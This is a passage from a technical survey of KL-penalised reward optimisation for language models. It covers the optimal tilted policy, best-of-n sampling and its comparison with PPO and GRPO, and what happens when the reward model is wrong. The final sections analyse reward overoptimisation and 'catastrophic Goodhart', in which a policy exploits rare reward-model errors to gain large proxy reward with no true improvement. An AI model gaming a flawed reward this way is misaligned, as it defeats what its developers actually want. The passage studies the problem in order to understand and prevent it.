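For example, if rewards under the reference model are exponential with mean 1, the optimum's rewards are also exponential, with mean $\beta/(\beta - 1)$, and a gain of $g$ requires a KL divergence of $g - \log(1+g)$ nats. A gain of 10 requires 7.6 nats, whereas Gaussian rewards with the same standard deviation would require 50. As $\beta$ falls towards 1, the gain grows without bound. At $\beta = 1$ or below, $Z_\beta$ is infinite and the penalised problem has no solution. With power-law tails, $Z_\beta$ is infinite at every $\beta$, and any KL limit above zero allows an arbitrarily large expected reward.

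Mroueh suggests deliberately choosing a reference model whose rewards have heavier tails. Such a model would occasionally produce exceptionally good responses, and alignment could make these common with a modest KL divergence from the reference model.

### An exact expression for the gain

A bound still leaves open how much reward the optimum actually gains. Monteiro Paes and colleagues answer this with an identity that needs no assumption about tails beyond the existence of the optimum. Taking logarithms in the formula for the tilted distribution gives

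$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z_\beta.$$

Averaging both sides over the responses of $\pi_\beta$ turns the first term on the right into $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Averaging over the responses of the reference model turns it into $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. Subtracting the second average from the first removes $\log Z_\beta$:

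$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\beta)\big].$$

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the three-response example at $\beta = 1$, the two divergences are 0.680 and 0.469 nats. They add up to 1.149, which equals the increase in expected reward from 0.400 to 1.549. The table repeats the calculation at other values of $\beta$ and adds the square-root bound with $\sigma = 1.078$.

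| $\beta$ | KL from optimum to reference | KL from reference to optimum | Gain ($\beta$ times the sum) | Square-root bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0030 | 0.0029 | 0.059 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 1.149 | 1.257 |
| 0.5 | 2.367 | 2.323 | 2.345 | 2.345 |
| 0.25 | 2.980 | 7.406 | 2.596 | 2.631 |

The penalty includes only the divergence in the first column, which here cannot exceed 3.00 nats, its value when the model always gives the excellent response. The divergence in the other direction grows without limit as the optimum stops giving responses that the reference model often gives, and at small $\beta$ it accounts for most of the gain in reward.

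Unlike the square-root bound, which holds for every policy, the identity holds only for the exact optimum. The identity also contains $\beta$ and the optimal policy, so using it to compute the gain requires more than the KL divergence.

### Does the identity contradict the square-root law?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their identity "disproves" the scaling of reward with the square root of KL divergence that earlier work had reported. Gaussian rewards are a simple test. If the reward has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference model, multiplying its density by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts the mean to $\mu + \sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the standard deviation alone. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is the same in both directions:

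$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

The identity then gives a gain of $\beta \times \sigma^2/\beta^2 = \sigma^2/\beta$. Since $\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}} = \sigma/\beta$, this gain equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Both results hold at every distance, so the identity cannot disprove the square-root law in general.

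The square-root law also holds approximately for other rewards when the policy is close to the reference model. If $Z_\beta$ is finite for large $\beta$, a Taylor expansion gives a gain of about $\sigma^2/\beta$ and a divergence of about $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, where $\sigma$ is now the ordinary standard deviation. In the example at $\beta = 10$, the gain calculated from the divergence using the square-root law is 0.057, and the actual gain is 0.059.

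Further from the reference model, the shape of the curve depends on how reweighting changes the reward's variance. A Gaussian reward keeps the same variance, so its gain follows the square root at every distance. An exponential reward becomes more variable, and its curve approaches a straight line. Bounded rewards eventually lose their variance, and their curves flatten. In the three-response example, the variance grows and then disappears, so the curve first rises above the square root fitted near the origin and later flattens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues are therefore right that the square root is not a universal formula for the optimum. It is still a correct upper bound under the sub-Gaussian condition, and it can be tight for rewards that are not Gaussian. At $\beta = 0.5$ in the table, for example, the gain and the bound agree to three decimals.

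The empirical claim was also weaker than "disproves" implies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised learned rewards with PPO and with best-of-n, using models from the GPT-3 family. They reported that a straight line in $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ did not fit the optimised score well for best-of-n. For both methods, they claimed only that the score's growth eventually looked roughly linear in that variable. They also did not measure the optimal curve. Almost all their PPO runs had no KL penalty, and they point out that a policy can move away from the reference model in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL divergence without improving the score.

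### Right and wrong answers

When a response is simply right or wrong, we can write the whole curve down. Suppose right answers have reward 1, wrong ones have reward 0, and the reference model is right with probability $p$. The cheapest way to be right with probability $q$ is to rescale the two groups without changing the proportions inside either, which costs

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

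At $q = 1$ this becomes $\log(1/p)$. Always being right therefore requires a distance of 2.3 nats from the reference model if that model is right one time in ten, 6.9 nats if it is right one time in a thousand, and 13.8 nats if it is right one time in a million.

The two-response example in the first section has $p = 0.1$, and a distance of 0.51 nats gives an accuracy of 50%. Reaching 90% takes 1.76 nats in total, and 99% takes 2.22. At 99% the slope has fallen to 0.147, so a developer who wants that accuracy from the exact optimum has to set $\beta$ to 0.147.

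The same formula applies to choosing the best of $s$ equally likely responses. Only one of them counts as right, so $p = 1/s$ and the KL divergence from the reference model is $\log s$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this to show that simple selection can nearly reach the square-root bound. In the paper's model, every possible response has a reward drawn independently from a Gaussian. A policy that draws a random set of $s$ responses and returns the best one has a KL divergence of at most $\log s$ nats, and its gain is the expected maximum of $s$ Gaussian draws. As $s$ grows, the ratio of this gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log s}$ approaches 1.

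The gain from choosing the best of several responses approaches the upper bound slowly as the number of responses grows. With 100 responses the gain is $2.51\sigma$ against a bound of $3.03\sigma$, and with 10,000 it is $3.85\sigma$ against $4.29\sigma$. When the budget $\kappa$ is below $\log 2$, even choosing the better of two responses exceeds it. For these budgets, Aouad and colleagues use a policy that draws two responses and is more likely, but not certain, to return the better one. It gains about $0.56\sigma\sqrt{\kappa}$, or 40% of the bound.

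### Estimating the curve from the reference model

For a real language model nobody knows the distribution of rewards, and the identity seems to require samples from the optimum, which nobody has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the gain. The probability ratio $\pi_\beta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ equals $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z_\beta$. To average any quantity $f$ over the optimum, we can multiply it by this ratio and average over the reference model instead. Since the ratio itself averages 1 under the reference model, the change in $f$ is a covariance:

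$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(f,\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z_\beta}\right).$$

In the three-response example at $\beta = 1$, the ratios are 0.42, 1.14 and 8.43. The average of ratio times reward is $0.25 \times 1.14 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 8.43 \times 3 = 1.549$. Subtracting the reference model's 0.400 gives the gain of 1.149 again. Setting $f$ to response length would predict how much longer the optimum's responses are. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also set $f$ to a second reward to study what happens when the training reward is wrong.

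To estimate the curve for a prompt, one draws $n$ responses from the reference model and scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Each response gets a weight $w_i = e^{r_i/\beta}/\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}$. After some rearrangement, the estimators are

$$\widehat{\text{gain}} = \sum_i w_i r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \widehat{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i w_i \log(n w_i).$$

The same scored responses serve for every $\beta$, so changing $\beta$ traces the whole curve without any training.

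Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this with 10,000 responses per prompt and $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10. A 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. The curves from 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly coincided over most of the range, so the researchers concluded that about 1,000 were enough. With only 10 or 100 responses, the estimated rewards were too low and the curves stopped too early. The estimates converged more slowly at small $\beta$.

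This is partly because the second estimator measures the divergence of the weights from equal weights on $n$ responses, which can't exceed $\log n$. That limit is 4.6 nats for 100 responses and 9.2 for 10,000. On the safety task the estimated curve ended at 9.14 nats, probably because of the number of samples rather than because alignment could achieve no more.

Statisticians call this kind of reweighting importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that it needs roughly $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ samples, provided that, under the target distribution, the log ratio of probabilities is usually close to its average. A typical response from the optimum is then about $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ times as likely under the optimum as under the reference model, so with far fewer samples all the weight very probably falls on responses that the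 optimum rarely gives. Their second theorem covers weights normalised by their own sum, as here.

A distance of 5 nats therefore needs about 150 samples, 9 nats about 8,000, and 20 nats almost 500 million. Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for news summaries. With Gaussian rewards of unit variance, the optimum at that value lies 50 nats from the reference model. Estimating it would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ samples, so no feasible sample could show whether the rewards are still Gaussian that far out.

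The condition on the log ratio also matters at short distances. Suppose the reference model gives the good response A once in a thousand times, as in the first section, and the target policy gives it half the time. The KL divergence is 2.76 nats, so the rule gives about 16 samples. But 16 samples from the reference model would include A less than 2% of the time, and even a thousand would miss it 37% of the time. The rule fails here because the log ratio is 6.2 for A and −0.7 otherwise, so it is never near its average of 2.76.

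A reward curve estimated from a finite sample is too low on average at every distance $\kappa$. The true curve is the minimum over $\beta$ of $\beta\kappa + \beta\log Z_\beta$, and the estimate of $\log Z_\beta$ is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the same theory to the probabilities of rare events, explains that too small a sample usually misses the largest weights, so the estimate comes out too low.

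Error bars may not reveal the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the sample variance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute their confidence bands by resampling their own data, which cannot add a high-reward response that the data never contained. They call the region above their curve unachievable, but a policy could lie somewhat above an estimated curve without violating the theory. The bias does not weaken their finding that PPO and GRPO fell well below the curve, since the true limit is likely even higher.

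## Best-of-n sampling: how close it comes to the optimum

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no training. It has no penalty term, but a small $n$ keeps it near the reference model. Its output follows a probability distribution, so best-of-n is itself a policy, and we can compare it with the optimal policy at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

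### The distribution of the best response

Let $F(y)$ be the rank of a response, meaning the share of the reference model's responses whose reward is no higher than that of $y$. Suppose that no two responses have the same reward and that each single response is very unlikely. The ranks of the reference model's responses are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. All $n$ draws have ranks below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the highest rank has density $nu^{n-1}$. Hence

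$$\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = n\,F(y)^{n-1}.$$

Best-of-4 sampling makes a response of median rank half as likely as it is under the reference model, and a response at the top four times as likely. In general, best-of-$n$ sampling makes no response more than $n$ times as likely.

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

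Best-of-n beats a single draw from the reference model with probability $n/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ independent draws is equally likely to be the best and $n$ of them belong to best-of-n. For $n = 4$, the win rate is 0.800 and the divergence is 0.636 nats.

### When the same response comes up twice

Beirami and colleagues prove that this KL formula, which researchers used for years as if it were exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-100 almost always returns the good one, and its KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats, and its value keeps growing with $n$.

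The formula never underestimates the KL divergence. To see why, we can order the responses by reward and give each an interval of $[0,1]$ as long as its reference probability. Drawing a response is then the same as picking a random point and reporting which interval contains it, and best-of-n reports the interval that contains the largest of $n$ points. The distribution of the largest point has exactly the divergence in the formula, and reporting only the interval discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence. The same construction gives the exact probability of each response, $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$, where $F^-(y)$ is the share of reference responses with strictly lower reward. The win rate $n/(n+1)$ is also an upper bound, because repeated responses cause ties. In the two-response example, the win rate never exceeds 0.75.

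The formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two draws from the reference model are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error at $n = 100$ is at most 0.02 nats, so the formula is accurate for long, varied answers. It fails for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model often gives the same answer. The formula can overstate the distance from the reference model but never understates it, so best-of-n's true trade-off between reward and distance is at least as good as in published curves that used the formula, including those of Gao and colleagues.

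Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses the reference probability $\varepsilon$ of the response that best-of-n returned:

$$\widehat{D}(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\Big[\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big] + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

The estimator assumes that the returned response is the top-ranked one and that each of the others has negligible probability. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, it reduces to the old formula, and when $n\varepsilon$ is large, it approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In the two-response example at $n = 2$, the true divergence is 0.131 nats, while the estimator gives 0.179 and the old formula gives 0.193. At $n = 100$, the estimator matches the true divergence.

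The estimator followed the true divergence closely on uniform distributions over 10 to 10,000 responses and on two toy distributions built to be difficult. Beirami and colleagues also tried it on four hand-picked prompts with Gemma 9B, a Google model. It was much tighter than the formula on the two prompts with predictable answers. Its variance can be high when a rare, high-reward response appears in some batches but not others. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials support the conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence, but nobody has proved this.

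### Win rate: almost the best possible

If the judge uses the same reward that selected a response, the response beats a random reference response with probability equal to its rank, $F(y)$. The win rate is therefore an expected reward, with $F(y)$ as the reward, so the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence is the reference model reweighted by $e^{F(y)/\beta}$. The last column below uses the $\beta$ that gives this policy the same divergence as best-of-n.

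| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.9901 | 0.9901 |

The two policies are so close because best-of-n is also a tilted distribution. Its ratio to the reference model, $nF^{n-1}$, is proportional to $e^{(n-1)\log F}$, so best-of-n is the exact optimum for the reward $\log F(y)$ at $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Near the top of the ranking, $\log F$ is almost equal to $F - 1$, which has the same optimal policy as $F$ because the two differ only by a constant. Apart from that constant, the rewards $\log F$ and $F$ differ mainly for poor responses, which both policies rarely give once $n$ is moderately large.

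*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) treats best-of-n and trained policies as members of one class of distributions, and also concludes that best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate. Like the table, the analysis assumes that each response has negligible probability. The result also depends on a judge who always prefers the response with the higher reward. With a Bradley-Terry judge, the win rates are lower and a different policy is best.

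### Expected reward: the size of the gaps matters

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, whereas the optimum for expected reward also depends on their size. In the earlier example, with rewards 0, 1 and 3 and reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, best-of-4 gives the three responses probabilities 0.240, 0.574 and 0.185. These probabilities would be the same if the top reward were 30 instead of 3. The expected reward under best-of-4 is 1.13, at a distance of 0.464 nats from the reference. The optimum at that distance has an expected reward of 1.32 because it puts more weight on the response with reward 3. Best-of-4 therefore achieves about 80% of the possible gain over the reference.

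The loss is smaller for Gaussian rewards, where the optimum attains the square-root bound. Best-of-n achieves 91% of the optimal gain at $n = 4$, 93% at $n = 100$ and 95% at $n = 10{,}000$.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show when the loss is exactly zero. Setting $nF^{n-1}$ equal to $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ and taking logarithms shows that $\log F$ must be a linear function of the reward. This happens only if rewards have a maximum $b$ and the shortfall $b - r$ follows an exponential distribution. If the mean shortfall is $s$, best-of-n is the exact optimum at $\beta = s/(n-1)$. A finite set of responses can't satisfy the condition exactly, but they show that for $d$ equally likely responses whose rewards approximate this distribution, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/d^2$.

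For other rewards, the correspondence between $n$ and $\beta$ is approximate. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under strong assumptions, that $\beta$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{2\log n}$. Halving $\beta$ then means raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

Best-of-n also loses some reward because it moves about the same distance from the reference model on every prompt. Suppose that rewards are Gaussian, with $\sigma = 1$ on half the prompts and $\sigma = 2$ on the other half. A policy with a single $\beta$ moves further on the second half, where each nat of KL divergence adds more reward. At the same average KL divergence, it gains 5% more reward than the best policy that must move equally far on every prompt.

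### Long responses

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the optimum become equivalent for long responses, under two assumptions. The model is memoryless, meaning that it draws every token independently from the same distribution, and the reward is the sum of a fixed score for each token. If responses have $m$ tokens and $n = e^{m\delta}$, then

$$\lim_{m\to\infty} \frac{1}{m}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = 0,$$

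where $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum at a distance of $m\delta$ nats.

Under these assumptions the reward depends only on how often each token appears. The chance that a long response of $m$ tokens has the token frequencies of a given distribution is about $e^{-mD}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of that distribution from the reference model's. Among $n = e^{m\delta}$ responses we should therefore find frequencies with a divergence up to about $\delta$ nats, and almost none beyond that. Best-of-n picks the frequencies with the highest reward in this range, as does the optimum.

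The theorem concerns the divergence per token, so the total divergence between the two policies may still grow with length, but more slowly than the length. It also requires $n$ to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token response needs $n = e^{50}$, far more than anyone could draw. A thousand samples of that length correspond to only 0.014 nats per token.

Real language models choose each token based on the earlier ones, and the correctness of a proof or the safety of an answer is not a sum of scores for separate tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax the first assumption by extending the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed window of preceding tokens, though the reward is still a sum of local terms. This is formally closer to a real model, which also has a finite window. But the theorem describes the limit in which responses are far longer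 than the window, and a modern model's window usually holds the entire response.

Yang and colleagues also report numerical checks without these assumptions. For random distributions over more than 1,000 responses, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum at the same KL budget stayed below 0.01 nats for every $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten responses, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Random rewards lack the structure of real ones, so experiments on language models are needed to test whether best-of-n comes this close to the optimum in practice.

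### The comparison with PPO and GRPO

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran such an experiment on the two tasks for which they estimated the optimal curve. For summarising, they used Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and a reward model of the same size. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B with prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, and trained a reward model from Zephyr-7B on human judgements of which of two responses was safer. They varied $n$ from 1 to 10,000 and measured the distance of best-of-$n$ with the estimator of Beirami and colleagues.

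The trained policies came from 28 configurations of GRPO and 28 of PPO, which varied in penalty strength, learning rate and other settings. The table gives each method's largest gain in reward within the range of the estimated curve.

| Largest gain in reward | BeaverTails, Zephyr-7B | TL;DR, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
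| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

GRPO reached 77% of the limit on safety and 73% on summaries, while PPO reached 75% on safety and 55% on summaries. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two best PPO runs on summaries out of their main plot because the results were noisy, and instead showed a run with a gain of 0.187. In their plots, best-of-n lies on or near the curve at every distance.

The agreement between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the curve from 10,000 samples per prompt, so it cannot rise above the average highest reward among 10,000 samples, which is also the expected reward of best-of-10,000. The two rows must therefore nearly agree at the largest distances from the reference model, even if the true limit is much higher. Their agreement at shorter distances is more informative, because the estimated curve is more reliable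 there. The evidence that PPO and GRPO fall short does not depend on the estimated curve, because best-of-n is a policy that can be run in practice, and it achieved a higher reward.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suspect that this shortfall reflects a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning, but tuning or the length of training could also explain some or all of it. Results for PPO varied greatly with the settings, from 0.92 to 2.08 on safety and from 0.01 to 0.21 on summaries, so a better configuration might exist outside the sweep. GRPO was steadier on safety, where all 13 runs fell between 1.89 and 2.12. On summaries, five GRPO runs with identical listed settings ranged from 0.249 to 0.277, so small differences between configurations may be due to chance.

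The study also can't show how the gap depends on model size, because it has only one model per task, so the larger model differs from the smaller one in task, data and reward too. Both models are small by current standards. The same reward model selected and scored the responses, so the results don't show which method gives better answers when that reward is wrong.

### The price of n samples

By the KL formula, best-of-n needs about $e^{\kappa+1}$ samples per answer to reach a distance of $\kappa$ nats from the reference model. This is about 400 samples at 5 nats, 60,000 at 10 nats and more than a billion at 20 nats. A trained model needs only one sample per answer, whatever its distance, so training can reach policies that best-of-n cannot reach in practice.

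Best-of-n is still attractive when preferences change often. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that a developer can apply an updated reward model without retraining the language model.

Some variants of best-of-n need fewer samples. Beirami and colleagues analyse one called rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one passes a reward threshold. If a share $w$ of reference responses pass, the method takes $1/w$ samples on average, has a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$ nats from the reference model and wins with probability $1 - w/2$. A win rate of 0.80 then takes 2.5 samples on average, compared with 4 for best-of-n, but the KL divergence is 0.92 nats rather than 0.64. Beirami and colleagues report that another variant, which selects among short blocks of text as the response grows, generally achieves similar trade-offs with a tenth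 as many samples.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer can also do the repeated sampling during training, so that the trained model generates only one response per prompt. The simplest way is to run best-of-n on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the winning responses, as Meta did for Llama 2, its 2023 family of models. Gui and colleagues instead developed a dedicated training method, BoNBoN. In their experiments, it achieved much higher win rates than other alignment methods that changed attributes not targeted by the reward by the same amount.

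Beirami and colleagues list several other methods of this kind, including BOND and variational best-of-n. The tilted form of best-of-n explains what such training can aim for. A policy that minimises its KL divergence from $\pi^{(n)}$ also maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log F(y)] - \frac{1}{n-1}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Imitating best-of-n sampling is thus another KL-penalised problem, with the logarithm of the rank as its reward. Rescaling the original scores or adding a constant for each prompt doesn't change this reward, because it depends only on rank. The developer has to estimate the rank by comparing each response with samples from the reference model, and a response that beats none of them gets an estimated rank of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The optimisation can also fail to reach the optimum, as PPO and GRPO did with the original reward.

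*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds how much reward a trained model can lose by giving one response instead of the best of $K$. The bound applies to rewards between 0 and 1 and to training on groups of $m$ responses. If those responses come from the reference model and $K < m$, the lost reward is at most $\beta\log m$ plus a multiple of the remaining training loss. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $m = 16$, the first term is 0.14. The multiplier in the second term is an upper limit on the ratio of a response's probability under any policy in the trained class to its probability under the reference model. Copying best-of-n exactly requires ratios of up to $n$, so the remaining training loss must be small for the bound to be useful at large $n$.

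## When the reward is wrong: what the KL penalty prevents and what it does not

Suppose that every response to a prompt has a true reward of 0, and a reward model scores all of them correctly except one, which it scores 20. The reference model produces that response once in a million samples. Over the reference model's responses, the mean squared error is only $10^{-6} \times 20^2 = 0.0004$, and a developer who checked 10,000 samples would have a 1% chance of seeing the mistake. But the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of producing that response by $e^{20/\beta}$. At $\beta = 2$ this factor is about 22,000, and the policy produces the response 2% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ it is 485 million, and the policy produces the response 99.8% of the time.

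Moving all the probability onto a response that is one in a million under the reference model produces a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. The penalty therefore outweighs a reward error below $13.8\beta$, but not one well above it. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of rarity, making the response a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 nats. A chi-squared penalty would be far larger, and best-of-1,000 sampling would return the response only about once in a thousand answers.

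### How much error a KL budget lets in

Let $\delta(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ be the error of the proxy reward. The inequality that gave the reward curve, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \le \beta\kappa + \beta\log Z_\beta$, holds for any function of the response. Putting the error in place of the reward gives, for every policy within $\kappa$ nats of the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta] \le s\kappa + s\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\delta/s}\big] \qquad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

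Here $s$ is a number we can choose to make the bound as small as possible. The average of $e^{\delta/s}$ is called the exponential moment of the error. In the opening example, with a budget of 5 nats, the best $s$ gives a bound of 8.2, and a policy that gives the overrated response 41% of the time reaches it.

If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma_\delta$, the bound implies that the gain in true reward is at least the gain in proxy reward minus $\sigma_\delta\sqrt{2\kappa}$. With $\sigma_\delta = 0.5$ and a distance of 8 nats, the gain in true reward is at most 2 units smaller than the gain in proxy reward. A small mean squared error is not enough for such a guarantee, because the exponential moment gives much more weight to large overestimates. In the example, this moment is 486 at $s = 1$. If the moment is infinite for every $s$, the bound is infinite too and guarantees nothing.

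### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the guarantee is false in that case, not just unproven. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Its first theorem shows that, for every heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward within any KL limit above zero. We saw this earlier for power-law tails.

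To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of the responses that score above it to $c/t$. These responses score at least $t$, so they add about $c$ or more to the expected score. The cost in nats is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\hat r > t)}.$$

With heavy tails, $\log(1/P(\hat r > t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence needed for a fixed gain in expected score shrinks to zero as the threshold $t$ rises. Suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Raising the total probability of responses that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the expected score by about 15 and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the total probability of responses that score above one million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

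Kwa and colleagues' second theorem is that, when a reward is light-tailed, a policy's average reward approaches the reference model's as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model goes to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies therefore have an enormous proxy reward, almost no divergence and almost no more true reward than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result holds however the error and the true reward are related.

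The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that other policies also achieve high penalised reward and may increase true reward too. With heavy tails, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the theory does not predict a single outcome.

A more definite result holds for a policy that accepts only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of accepted responses converges to that of the reference model as the threshold rises. For example, if the true reward has a standard normal distribution and the error has the $t^{-3}$ tail, accepted responses have an average true reward of 0.3 at a threshold of 10 but only 0.03 at a threshold of 100, because such a high score almost always comes from a very large error.

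### Light tails and the independence assumption

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward do much less harm. Reweighting by $e^{(r^*+\delta)/\beta}$ is the same as reweighting by $e^{r^*/\beta}$ and then by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and under independence the second step does not change the distribution of true rewards. The optimum therefore has the same expected true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same $\beta$. If the true reward has no upper limit, this expected reward grows without bound as $\beta$ falls, which is the paper's main positive theorem. The argument requires $Z_\beta$ to be finite at every $\beta$, which fails for exponential tails, even though the paper's definition counts them as light.

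Independent errors still waste distance. For Gaussian true rewards and errors with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma_\delta$, the gain in true reward at $\kappa$ nats is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\kappa}\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_\delta^2}}.$$

When the two standard deviations are equal, the policy achieves 71% of the gain that a perfect reward would give at that distance, and half of the proxy's gain is a gain in the true reward.

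Independence is unlikely in practice, because the same features of a text can affect both its true reward and the reward model's error. It is also not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Accepting responses with a proxy reward above 1 gives an average true reward of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers this to 0.32, because most accepted responses are then mediocre ones with large positive errors.

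The limit at very high thresholds is 1, not 0 as the paper states, because among the mediocre responses, those with the highest true reward need the smallest error to pass the threshold. The conclusion still holds, since with independent Gaussian errors the true reward would rise without bound.

### Tails in real reward models, and bounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and its probability under Llama was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used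 it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is less likely for these two models, but they are weak evidence about rare errors. A set of 16,000 samples would miss the overrated response in the opening example 98% of the time. The researchers also measured the proxy reward and not its error, which would require knowing the true reward. They acknowledge that their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

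Developers can prevent the theorem's catastrophic case by capping the reward, as Kwa and colleagues agree, but a capped reward can still produce a bad optimum. In the opening example, the rewards lie between 0 and 20, and the optimum at $\beta = 1$ is almost entirely wrong. To keep the probability of a response that is one-in-a-million under the reference model below 1%, developers must cap its advantage at about $9.2\beta$ or less. At $\beta = 0.03$, the scores would have to fit within a range of 0.28.

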